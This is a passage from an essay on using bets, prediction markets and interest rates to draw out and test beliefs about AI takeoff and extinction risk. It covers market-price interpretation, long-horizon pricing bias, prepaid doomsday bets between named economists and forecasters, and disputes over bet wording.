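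This expression is smallest when *p* = *q*, so a forecaster who dislikes risk does best by publishing his real belief. The expression is also his expected Brier score.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib in 2013 that betting is a very good way to discover what people really think and who is right. In his "Bettor's Oath", he promises not to shame a losing opponent, because he believes a loser has more honour than people who never risk being wrong.

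The economist Noah Smith objected that a bet need not reveal its maker's beliefs. A LessWrong post, *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, quotes his argument that a bet's risk depends on how it relates to everything else the bettor owns. Smith had arranged some of his bets so that he couldn't lose. In *Bets and Beliefs*, on his blog Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok accepted the point about those bets but thought such cases unusual. He had once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a question, and he could not have hedged that bet in any market. He added that betting, as a tax on loose talk, also reduces the amount of it, because people think harder before they speak.

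Christiano's experience supports that last claim, since he raised his Olympiad estimate after going through old problems. Tabarrok's reply on hedging is incomplete, because Ben can distort his odds without finding a perfect offset, as long as the bet tends to pay when his shares fall. But a $100 bet is too small to protect a career at an AI company. At the stakes people have put on takeoff so far, pride and publicity probably distort the odds more than hedging does.

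Cowen feared that an obligation to bet would become a tax on ideas. In response, Caplan narrowed his claim in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, arguing that the norm should apply to people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Yudkowsky could fairly say that he had been thinking out loud about Codex revenue, but this defence weakens the longer someone uses the same idea to explain events.

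### What a market price averages

A prediction market has many traders, and people usually read its price as the crowd's probability. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), Charles Manski asked what justified this reading. His example was a contract that cost 75 cents in October 2002 and would pay $1 if Saddam Hussein lost power in Iraq by June 2003.

Manski assumed that traders care only about average winnings, so each spends their whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. At a price of 75 cents, a dollar buys 1⅓ contracts on the event or four contracts against it. The two sides must hold equal numbers of contracts, so traders must bet three dollars on the event for every dollar against it. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, then 75% of traders must think the event is more than 75% likely.

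In general, the price π equals the share of traders whose probability is higher than π. The traders' average belief can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π². For the Saddam contract, that is between 56% and 94%. At a price of 50 cents the average could be from 25% to 75%, while at 5 cents it must be below 10%. The price also doesn't show how much the traders disagree. They could all be near 75%, or some could be almost certain while the rest think the event nearly impossible.

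Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper "something of a red herring", since advocates had claimed that prices predict well and Manski hadn't shown that any other way of combining opinions predicts better. Evidence from elections supports the advocates. Caleb Maresca's *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a comparison of the Iowa election markets with 964 polls over five US presidential elections, in which the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. But this evidence helps only with questions that resemble elections, where people can check hundreds of past prices, and nobody has such a record for takeoffs.

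Justin Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered Manski on his own ground. They gave traders logarithmic preferences, like Ana's above. A trader with budget *y* and belief *q* then buys

*y*(*q* − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts, where a negative number means betting against the event. Purchases and sales must cancel out, which happens only when π is the average belief weighted by budget.

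Suppose Ana brings $1,000 and a belief of 70%, and Ben brings $100 and a belief of 20%. The price is

(1,000 × 70% + 100 × 20%) / 1,100 ≈ 65%.

Ana buys about 201 contracts for about $132, which is 13% of her budget. Ben takes the other side and risks about $69 of his $100. The simple average of their beliefs is 45%, so a reader who took the market price of about 65% as a typical trader's belief would be 20 points too high. If both traders cared only about average winnings, the price would be 70%. Ben would run out of money before he could push it any lower, so his opinion would not affect the price.

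Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other preferences. When beliefs were spread over about ten percentage points, the price was typically within a point of the average belief, with larger errors near 0 and 100 and in Manski's own case. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while 62% of people polled thought he was more likely to win. Under every set of preferences Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried, these two facts implied an average belief of close to 55% that he would win.

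I find their answer convincing for elections, but it assumes that the event affects traders' wealth only through the contract itself, and an AI takeoff would violate that assumption. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI doubles everybody's wealth within four years. With logarithmic preferences, a dollar would be worth half as much to traders if the contract pays, so the contract trades at about 18 cents even though everyone believes the probability is 30%. Maresca adds that prices also drift towards 50% when the answer is years away.

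### A willing opponent is evidence

Ana should also ask why Ben is willing to bet. Suppose they both start at 50% on some question, and each then privately sees the result of a different test that is right 80% of the time. Ana's test comes back positive, which moves her to 80%, and Ben's comes back negative, which moves him to 20%. Both would now be willing to bet at even odds.

But Ana knows that Ben would bet against the event only if his test said no. When she combines his result with her own, the two cancel out and her estimate returns to 50%. Ben can reason the same way, so neither expects to gain from the bet. If Ben's test were right 90% of the time, Ana's estimate should fall to about 31%, and the bet would be a bad one for her.

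Under the no-trade theorem, private information alone gives two people no reason to bet with each other if they started with the same beliefs, reason correctly, know this about each other, and have no other motive to trade. Whatever one gains from a bet, the other loses. If both agree to a bet, they must also agree on its average value, which can't be positive for both of them.

People bet anyway, so at least one of the conditions must fail. Some bettors are hedging, some enjoy betting, and some overrate their own judgment. In the takeoff debate, the most important failure is probably that people start from different beliefs. Christiano and Yudkowsky had read the same papers and argued for hours, but they disagreed about how to generalize from AlphaGo or from human evolution. Christiano learned little new from Yudkowsky's willingness to bet.

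The theorem matters much more when one side may have private information. Someone who offers the public even odds on next month's benchmark score should expect people who have seen the model to take the bet. Secrecy about unreleased systems makes this a constant problem for bets on AI, and it gives bettors a reason to name a specific opponent instead of opening the bet to anyone.

A market is efficient if its price reflects everything that any trader knows. Manski pointed out that proofs of market efficiency assume that traders started with the same beliefs. Without that assumption, a price can be a compromise, weighted by budget, among people who would still disagree after sharing all their evidence.

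### Interest rates as a bet on transformation

Few people trade contracts on takeoff, but almost everyone with savings makes choices that depend on what they expect of the future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that real (after-inflation) interest rates should therefore reveal what investors expect from AI. People who expect to be far richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save now, so lenders become scarce and rates rise.

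In a standard economic formula, the real interest rate is roughly people's impatience, plus the growth rate of consumption times a multiplier for how quickly extra money loses its value to them, plus the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, a multiplier of 1 and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30% a year, the authors' rough benchmark for transformation, would raise it to 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add five percentage points.

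Stock prices are a worse guide because the two outcomes push them in opposite directions. In January 2023, Chow and colleagues interpreted low long-term real interest rates to mean that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

Uncertainty weakens the effect a good deal. Suppose a ten-year bond would yield 1% after inflation if nobody expected transformation, but investors think there is some chance that within ten years they will be dead, or so rich that the repayment won't matter. They value the bond only in the remaining cases, so its price falls by a percentage equal to that chance.

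| Chance that repayment becomes worthless within ten years | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 8.2% |

By this calculation, a market would look almost ordinary if investors gave transformation a 10% chance, but the effect would be unmistakable if they gave it a 50% chance.

Real interest rates have risen a lot since 2023. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but, in his view, still within historical norms. He thought this rate ruled out a confident market forecast of 30% growth soon, but that it couldn't show whether investors expected 5%. By August the rate was near 3%, according to CNA's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. *Inflationsgeschützte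 US-Anleihen* (2026), from a German investment site, reported that ten-year inflation-protected US bonds yielded 2.903% at the 19 November auction, the most since July 2002.

The table's method would put the possibility of transformation within ten years at about 17% if that possibility explained the whole increase from 1% to 2.9%, but much of the increase probably has a simpler cause. CNA's analysts attributed it to heavy government borrowing and to bond sales by technology companies, which had issued almost $220 billion by mid-August, against $108 billion in all of 2025. Cowen predicted this in 2024, arguing in *AI could have a surprising effect on interest rates* that an AI boom would raise real rates for a long time because companies would need so much capital. Companies can borrow heavily because they expect good profits, even if nobody expects 30% growth.

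*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found, however, that long-term US bond yields fell on average around the 30 major model releases it studied between November 2022 and December 2025. The average fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases where the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier. Under the simple theory, yields should have risen if investors had thought those releases brought either a boom or extinction closer.

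In the simplest version of the theory, such a fall means that investors lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Neither is an obvious response to good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, for example that AI gains may go to wealthy households that save a lot, or may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but their data can't show which effect investors expect.

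The theory behind the argument is also less settled than the formula suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments that add decades of life, some will save more to afford them. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Merely expecting the technology raises one-year rates in the model to 10–16%, compared with about 3%, but actual rates have not risen nearly that far.

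Interest rates may also track the expectations of ordinary savers better than those of the best-informed investors. An investor who is sure that transformation is near can spend more, but one person's spending doesn't change world saving. She could bet that rates will rise, but she profits only if many other people change their minds while money still matters. Otherwise she loses even if she is right about AI. Rates are weak evidence about the shape of takeoff as well. A gradual takeoff should raise them early, at least through investment, while an abrupt one that few people expect may never show up in them.

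### The challenge to short the market

Cowen has pressed AI pessimists to short the stock market, a bet that gains when prices fall. In August 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* quoted a reply by the writer Tom Chivers. He thought shorting was a terrible idea because he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, and he saw some risk that AI would kill everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless.

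Cowen answered that a pessimist can keep her shares and also spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts, contracts that pay only if prices fall well below today's level. He thought most bad scenarios include a period of alarm in which she could cash in the puts. He suspected that people who don't buy them believe, deep down, that AI won't be so bad.

Some pessimists replied that AI would control everything before anyone started to worry. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen called this absurd, since these pessimists were already worried themselves. He asked why mounting evidence would not convince others too and, if no evidence could, why the pessimists were so sure.

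He has a point against anyone who cites this year's incidents as warnings and also expects investors to notice nothing until the end. But investors can notice the incidents and keep buying, because the incidents are also evidence that AI is becoming more powerful and more profitable. CNA reported that stocks were at record highs in August. An index put that was out of the money when bought expires worthless if the index is at a record high on the expiry date.

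A person may decline to buy a put because they think a payout is less likely than the price implies. Suppose a one-year put costs $1 and pays $20 in a crash, so its implied probability of a crash is 5%. Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, but only a 1% chance in any one year of a crash that leaves time to collect. She should expect to get back 20 cents per dollar. Cowen's comparison with insurance is fair, since people reasonably buy insurance that loses money on average, but declining expensive insurance doesn't show that Ana thinks AI is safe.

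Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, wrote in September that the investment advice he hears from people worried about AI is mostly to buy. Some had told him to buy Nvidia, which paid off well. For an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He admitted it was "a little embarrassing" for them to look so much like optimists. Cowen doesn't accept such purchases as evidence of conviction, because a person can be completely wrong and still earn a normal return on shares.

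Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, answered in the autumn that valuing American stocks on a pessimist's assumptions gives roughly their existing price, about 20 times expected yearly earnings. In a simple formula, a share's price divided by its yearly earnings equals 1 / (required return + yearly chance of losing everything − earnings growth). With a required return of 8%, growth of 3% and no risk of extinction, that is 1/0.05, or 20. Adding five points of growth from AI and a 5% yearly chance of extinction leaves it at 20, so two people with these views could hold the same shares and never find a price at which to trade.

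The assumption of a fixed 8% rate is weak because faster growth and a chance of extinction should both raise interest rates. Shapira titled the next part of the discussion "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me".

Caplan had objected to this use of markets years earlier, when Cowen said that people's portfolios were their real bets. He wrote in Econlib that a forecast that unemployment will fall to 4% gives nobody a reason to buy shares if share prices already assume it. Betting against someone who denies the forecast tests it directly. Forecasts about takeoff have the same problem. A pessimist who expects a gradual takeoff, with years of visible disruption before the worst, has some reason to consider buying puts. One who expects the economy to run near trend until the last few weeks has almost none, so her refusal to buy follows from her view.

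## Long waits, and payouts that come too late to matter

Bets on takeoff often pay too late for the winner to use the money. Money committed to a bet for years could also have earned a return elsewhere.

### What waiting costs

Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if some event happens within five years. Ana thinks the event is 60% likely, so she expects to turn 50 cents into 60. That would be an excellent return if the contract paid out tomorrow, but over five years it is only 3.7% a year. A bond yielding 4% would turn her 50 cents into about 61 with less risk, a point Maresca makes with a similar example. Ana therefore has no reason to buy, even though she thinks the price is ten cents too low.

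Betting against the event also costs 50 cents, so at the same interest rate it is worthwhile only for people who think the event is less than 39% likely. Anyone whose estimate is between 39% and 61% stays out. Page and Clemen (2013) call this the no-trade region in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* If a contract costs π and money invested elsewhere would grow by a factor of β before the contract settles, the region runs from 1 − (1 − π)β to πβ.

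Long waits pull prices towards 50%. At 50 cents, waiting discourages both sides equally, but at other prices it doesn't, because the two sides put up different amounts of money, as Werner Antweiler showed in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*. If a contract costs 20 cents, a buyer who thinks it is worth 22 cents expects a 10% return. Someone who thinks it is worth 18 cents must put up 80 cents to bet against it and expects to get back 82, a return of 2.5%. If a safe investment would earn 8% over the same period, only the buyer takes part, so the price drifts up. At 80 cents, the same effect pushes the price down.

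In a market on takeoff, this pull could be strong. Suppose a contract on explosive economic growth within ten years costs 25 cents, and Ben is certain that the growth won't happen. Betting against it would turn 75 cents into $1, a return of 2.9% a year. With bonds at 4%, Ben shouldn't bet until the price rises above 32 cents. A price of 30 cents could therefore persist even if most people thought explosive growth was impossible.

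Waiting can cost believers even more, because someone who expects an AI boom probably expects shares to do well too. If Ana thinks her shares will return 15% a year, she expects them to double in five years, so she shouldn't pay 50 cents for the five-year contract even if she is certain it will pay.

### How much prices are distorted

Page and Clemen studied 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a betting site that has since closed. Nearly all the markets lasted more than a month. Contracts trading at 20 cents paid off 15.3% of the time, and those trading at 80 cents paid off 87.4% of the time. Prices were further from the actual payoff rates in political markets, where the rates were 10.9% and 92.8%, and for trades made more than 100 days before the question was settled. Only traders with fairly low discount rates, who didn't mind waiting for their money, could have profited by correcting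 the prices.

Prices very close to 0 or 100 were about right, although under the paper's model nobody should buy long-lived contracts at such prices. The paper suggests that some traders enjoy gambling or want to use the price to send a message.

In real markets, people also know less about distant events, so it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from the wait itself. Maresca tried to separate the two effects with 400 simulated markets, each with ten GPT-5.2 traders. Each trader started with $10,000 and privately saw the results of 200 random draws from the event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. After ten rounds of trading, the traders divided their remaining cash between a safe asset and a risky one modelled on shares. Some markets settled after four days and others after two years, and in half of each group the traders earned interest on their contracts.

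| Wait | Interest on contracts | Average error in the final price | Wealth held in contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 points | 75% |
| 4 days | Yes | 2.0 points | 74% |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 points | 17% |
| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 points | 62% |

Without interest, the longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error, far less than the roughly six points that an extension of Antweiler's theory predicted. Interest removed about 83% of the added error. The wait had a much greater effect on how much money traders would commit than on the error.

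Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem, and suggests that much of the apparent mispricing in real markets reflects uncertainty about distant events. But uncertainty alone doesn't explain Page and Clemen's figures. It should move prices closer to 50 cents, but if traders judged it correctly, contracts at 80 cents would still pay off 80% of the time. Maresca's simulation also left out cautious AI traders, the ones most likely to stay away, because they put almost all their money elsewhere in trial runs. A contract on takeoff could easily last five times as long as the longest simulated market.

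Two large prediction markets now pay interest on open positions, Kalshi since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. When Maresca wrote, the rates were 3.25% and 4%. That nearly compensates someone who would otherwise keep the money in a savings account, but not Ana, who would otherwise hold shares. The platforms pay interest on a contract's current value, so if she buys at 50 cents and the price falls to 25, her interest halves. Antweiler proposed that the market operator instead invest traders' money in a portfolio that suits each trader's appetite for risk.

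### Leaving the stakes where they are

Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's register of public wagers, shows how expensive it can be to hand over the stakes. Bettors must accept even odds, and the winner's charity receives the money. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern assumed that the foundation's fund earns 3% a year while shares earn 7%. Someone who wants their charity to end up with more than an ordinary investment would have given it must then satisfy

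2*p* × 1.03ᵗ > 1.07ᵗ,

where *p* is their chance of winning and *t* is the length of the bet in years. They need a 54% chance for a two-year bet and 73% for a ten-year one. Beyond about 18 years, even certainty isn't enough.

The investor Warren Buffett made the best-known Long Bet, wagering about $1 million from 2008 that an index of American shares would beat a selection of hedge funds. He won easily, but by early 2017 the index had risen 85%, so his charity would have done almost as well if he had simply bought shares. (He didn't leave the money in the foundation's fund.)

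People who trust each other can avoid this cost by keeping their stakes until one of them loses. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's group wins if US output per person grows by 15% within a year by the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the bettors rely on one another's reputations instead of putting money into escrow, an account held by a third party, and they adjust the stakes for inflation. The bet settles as soon as official figures show the growth, so MacAskill's group could collect before 2034.

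The bettors can therefore invest their stakes as they like until then. Over seven years, though, some of them could die, go broke or fall out. Ho would owe $200,000 if he lost, so his opponents have to trust him much more than customers of a market have to trust one another.

### Settling before the answer is known

Some people don't want to wait seven years at all. Barnett and Besiroglu conceded their 2022 bet on AI milestones long before the deadline, but nothing obliged them to. In *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), Besiroglu described a way to make early settlement part of the agreement:

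1. Two people bet on a distant claim at odds they both accept.
2. After a fixed period, such as five years, each privately reports their current probability to an intermediary, who announces both numbers at once.
3. Either person can then end the bet. The payment depends on how far the average of the two reports has moved from the original odds.
4. Each must accept further bets from the other at odds based on the probability they reported, so that a false report is costly.
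5. If neither ends the bet, they report again after another five years, until they settle or the answer arrives.

Suppose Ana and Ben each stake $1,000 on whether something will happen by 2045, with Ana betting that it will. Ana has in effect paid $1,000 for a contract that pays $2,000 if it happens, a price of 50%. In 2031 Ana reports a probability of 90% and Ben reports 50%, for an average of 70%. That is 20 points above the price Ana paid, so Ben can end the bet by paying her 20% of $2,000, or $400.

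Ben could avoid paying by reporting 10%, which would bring the average back to 50%. But Ana could then buy a new $1,000 contract from him at 10%. She would pay $100 for something Ben thinks is worth $500, so he would expect to lose the $400 he had saved. Lowering his report by *d* points saves him *d*/2 percent of the old contract's size and costs him an expected *d* percent of the new one's. He therefore expects to lose money by lying if the new contract is more than half the size of the old one. Besiroglu said only that the further bets should be fairly large.

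The commenter Dagon expected any scheme that relies on people's "true odds" to fail. People who disagree often think the other person is weighing the evidence badly, so neither has much reason to expect the other to change their mind before the question is settled. Dagon thought they should find and bet on shorter-term questions where their models differ.

Michael St Jules pointed out that people might have to accept further bets on either side to keep them honest, and that outside bets on the same question could undermine even that. Besiroglu agreed, but would limit the obligation to the two original bettors because having to trade with everyone would be a big commitment.

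St Jules also objected that one bettor could owe the other money even if neither had changed their mind. Suppose Ana believes 80% and Ben believes 45% when they bet at 50%. If both still hold those views after five years, their average is 62.5% and Ben owes Ana $250. Besiroglu replied, correctly, that people who negotiate better odds always expect to make more, but an observer might still take the payment as a sign that events had favoured Ana. The bettors could fix this by writing down their probabilities at the start and setting the odds at the midpoint, here 62.5%, so that a payment would mean their average had moved.

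The threat of a further bet also works only if the bettors care about its payout, which could be another decade away. Someone who thinks the world will be unrecognizable by then has little to fear from lying in the report. St Jules's alternative, which doesn't rely on the bettors' honesty, is to bet on how a busy prediction market or a Metaculus forecast will move over the next few years, although the bettors would then be predicting other people's opinions.

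### When the winner can't use the money

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, described the other obstacle in *How can I bet on short timelines?* He gave about a 50% chance that a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change how AI turned out, would come by 2030. Money would be useful to him only before that point, so a bet that paid out afterwards was worth approximately nothing.

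The usual solution is a prepaid bet, in which the optimist pays at once and the pessimist repays more if the world goes on. In January 2017, Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a later bet with the same terms and deadline but larger amounts. Caplan paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who has campaigned against AI development, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation.

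Colbourn had already made a larger bet of this kind in 2024 with Vasco Grilo, who thinks extinction is very unlikely and wanted to raise more money for animal welfare. As Grilo explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024), he gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports. Colbourn will pay €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027.

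To work out when these terms suit a pessimist, suppose that, apart from the risk of extinction, he values $1 today as much as $1.05 in a year's time, after inflation. In 2017, $100 was then worth as much to him as $189 in 2030, because 1.05¹³ ≈ 1.89. He must repay $200, but only if the world survives. If he thinks the chance of extinction is *p*, he gains on average when

(1 − *p*) × 200 < 189,

which means when *p* is above about 6%. (Caplan later described the bet as lasting 12 years, and that would give about 10%.) In 2026, with a little under four years to go, $250 was worth about $300 in 2030 money. Colbourn therefore needed *p* to be above about 40%.

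| Bet | Paid at once | Repaid if the world goes on | Time | Equivalent real interest rate | Break-even chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 21% | 40% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | just under 4 years | about 20% | about 40% |

If the risk is spread evenly over time, the 2017 terms suit anyone who thinks the yearly chance of extinction is above about 0.5%, while the 2026 terms suit only those who think it is above about 13%. Caplan argued that people worried about AI should find the newer bet more attractive, because AI has advanced faster than most people expected. But to break even, they would need a yearly estimate more than 25 times as high as under the 2017 terms.

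The bet doesn't show that Yudkowsky's probability was above 6%. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and he joked that he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world. He wrote under Caplan's post that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view.

### Would a loan do as well?

The break-even figures assume that the pessimist spends the money before extinction. A commenter on Grilo's bet argued that how much someone consumes matters, not how much they own. If Yudkowsky invested the $100 at 5% instead of spending it, he would have $189 in 2030. He would owe $200 if humanity survived, for a loss of $11, and if it didn't, both the investment and the debt would be worthless. He couldn't profit either way, however likely he thought extinction was.

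The same reasoning applies to Caplan, who could have kept the $100 invested until 2030. He would lose that investment too if the world ended, so the chance of extinction doesn't affect his calculation. He called the wager "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", the rate at which the invested $100 would have doubled by 2030. His willingness to bet is therefore weak evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is, though he has made his opinion clear in other ways.

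The economist Scott Sumner asked how the 2017 bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world. Financially, the bet differs only in its interest rate. Chow and colleagues, who study interest rates for evidence of what investors expect from AI, made a similar point, that people who think markets underrate AI can borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety.

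A commenter on Grilo's post told Colbourn that he could have borrowed €10,000 and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%. Even at 15%, he would have owed about €16,700 by January 2028, less than the €20,000 he agreed to pay. But he also wanted to show publicly that he was serious, and he thought a donation to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than one twice as large in 2028.

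Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the time left, and that they obviously would if they took their view seriously. That may be fair to someone who expects to be dead in three years, but it is less fair to Ana, who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. That is about 2.2% a year, so a loan's interest rate should seem about two points lower to her. Most people wouldn't borrow massively just because rates had fallen by two points, and she still has an 80% chance of having to repay.

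### Will the pessimist pay?

In an ordinary bet each side risks not being paid, but in a prepaid bet only the optimist takes that risk. Grilo assumed that he could otherwise have earned 5% a year on shares, so he needed to recover at least 60% of the promised €20,000 on average. He expected to recover 90%. With the 2017 terms and the same 5% return, Caplan would have needed to recover 94%. The interest rates on the newer bets are high enough to make up for many missed payments, so they don't have to reflect the optimist's views on extinction.

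The person most likely to accept a prepaid bet may also have the weakest reasons to repay it. One commenter under Grilo's post argued that someone who expects the world to end within four years should spend everything and worry about their reputation only if they survive. Colbourn replied that this willingness to burn common goods for short-term gain had created the danger, and that he valued his reputation more than the amounts at stake.

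Security would protect the optimist, but it usually deprives the pessimist of the extra spending money the bet was meant to provide. If Colbourn had to lock away €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would have less to spend before the end than if he hadn't bet at all. Yudkowsky made this objection when the two discussed such bets. A house would be better security, since its owner can go on living in it, but Colbourn had heard that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. He had offered to bet up to $250,000, and he said the difficulty of guaranteeing payment was holding up other deals.

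Kokotajlo looked for stakes other than money. In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (2020), he offered to pay people who expected AI to take longer if they promised to admit publicly that he was right if they later moved a long way towards his view. He recognized that they would be the ones deciding whether they had moved, and that the promise would give them a reason to decide they hadn't. He also suggested paying for recorded conversations and swapping hours of work. Rohin Shah said he would agree to the promise, and would talk for $1,000 an hour, but wouldn't work on projects he didn't believe in. Public credit at least has value before the point of no return, provided the question is settled by then.

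### Transformation without extinction

Caplan wins his bet with Yudkowsky if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" in 2030. If AI remakes the economy by 2028 and people survive, Yudkowsky pays whether the change took three years or three days. The bet is about whether humans go extinct by a certain date, so we would learn almost nothing about takeoff from its outcome.

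A commenter under Caplan's post described a more specific wager: he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000 plus inflation if someone builds a superintelligent AI that doesn't share human goals and the world survives. He collects only if such an AI exists, so this bet comes closer to testing what happens after one is built.

People who expect a boom rather than extinction face a milder version of Kokotajlo's problem. Their winnings will still buy things, but they will need the money less. The fast-growth side of the August 2026 bet risks $1 to win $4, so it breaks even at a 20% chance of winning. If the growth would also double their wealth, the $4 is worth only $2 to someone with logarithmic preferences, and the break-even chance rises to 33%. Someone who put the chance at 30% would refuse the bet, even though it pays well on average in dollars.

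Prepayment could fix this too. Moll could give MacAskill $40,000 now, and MacAskill could repay $50,000 plus interest if fast growth doesn't come. Apart from interest, MacAskill would end up $40,000 ahead with fast growth and $10,000 behind without it, but he could use the money now. Moll would have to trust him to pay $50,000 instead of $10,000. The actual agreement sends MacAskill's winnings to a charity that works on AI risk, which might need the money more during a boom than it does today.

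Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that pays Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000. If his income follows the world's and he values money logarithmically, a dollar will be worth eight times as much to him at the lower threshold as at the upper one. The bet is therefore much more useful to him as insurance against a collapse than as a wager on a boom.

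### A bet that one side can win only near the end

Christiano's 2021 offer to Yudkowsky shows how hard it is to write a fair bet on takeoff itself. He gave a 25% chance that, before 2045, automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% a year for four years in a row. Such growth would increase output by at least 46%. It would be a good sign of a gradual takeoff, and Christiano could collect while the economy was still working.

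Yudkowsky would have to wait much longer. If the world carried on, he couldn't be sure of winning until 2042, when it would be too late for a new four-year run to finish before 2045. He could win sooner only if the end was so close that four years of growth had become impossible. Christiano suggested this might mean a year of 50% growth straight after one of less than 10%. But then Yudkowsky would collect just before the money became useless, if anyone agreed in time that the condition had been met. Christiano called this "kind of unsatisfying". He would have given a higher probability without the 2045 deadline, but then Yudkowsky would have found it even harder to win.

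A prepaid version would work better. At a probability of 25%, Christiano would pay $1 at the start, and Yudkowsky would repay $4 plus interest if the four years of growth happened. Yudkowsky would have his money before the end, and nobody would have to judge how near the end was. But he would also keep the dollar if AI stalled and growth stayed near 3% until 2045, so a win for him wouldn't show that takeoff was abrupt, or even that it had happened.

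## Who decides the outcome, and by what wording

Even a bet with a good measure, fair odds and a useful payout can end in an argument about who won. Caplan dismissed the plain-English summary of his disagreement with Karnofsky as "vague poetry", and the two spent about a month agreeing on literal terms. Agreeing on terms should take roughly that long, because most arguments start with a case that nobody thought of when writing the rules. Bettors can prevent many of these arguments by settling in advance how the winner will be decided.

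### A deadline with two meanings

In the Math Olympiad wager, Yudkowsky and Christiano gave probabilities for slightly different events. Yudkowsky's was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's was for an AI built before one of the contests. If a company had finished an AI in October 2025 that then solved July's problems, only Yudkowsky's event would have happened.

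Christiano discussed the deadline a few days before the 2025 contest, in a comment on Manifold's market about the bet. He thought he would have said 10% instead of 8% if companies had had until December to attempt that summer's problems. He preferred the earlier deadline because nobody would then have to judge whether a company had tuned its system to problems it had already seen. He wrote that he wouldn't love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory on a late attempt, but wouldn't think it crazy either, and that in that case "we just weren't predicting the same event."

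The market's own rule made the problem worse. It would pay out if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so Yudkowsky, who stood to gain from a yes, could have settled it alone. Christiano thought it would probably pay out on a late-2025 claim, even though he had bet on something else. The July result met both deadlines, so none of this affected the outcome, but Manifold did not mark the market as resolved until 9 December.

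A second problem came from the IMO Grand Challenge, the public contest whose definition the two men had borrowed. Its rules required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the Olympiad. In 2021 Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and gave his 16% for the capability alone. Christiano's final wording referred to the challenge's "time controls etc." without saying whether "etc." included the open-source rule. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had published its model before the 2025 contest, so a judge who applied the rules literally could have turned Yudkowsky's win into a loss. People who borrow a definition for a bet should say which parts apply.

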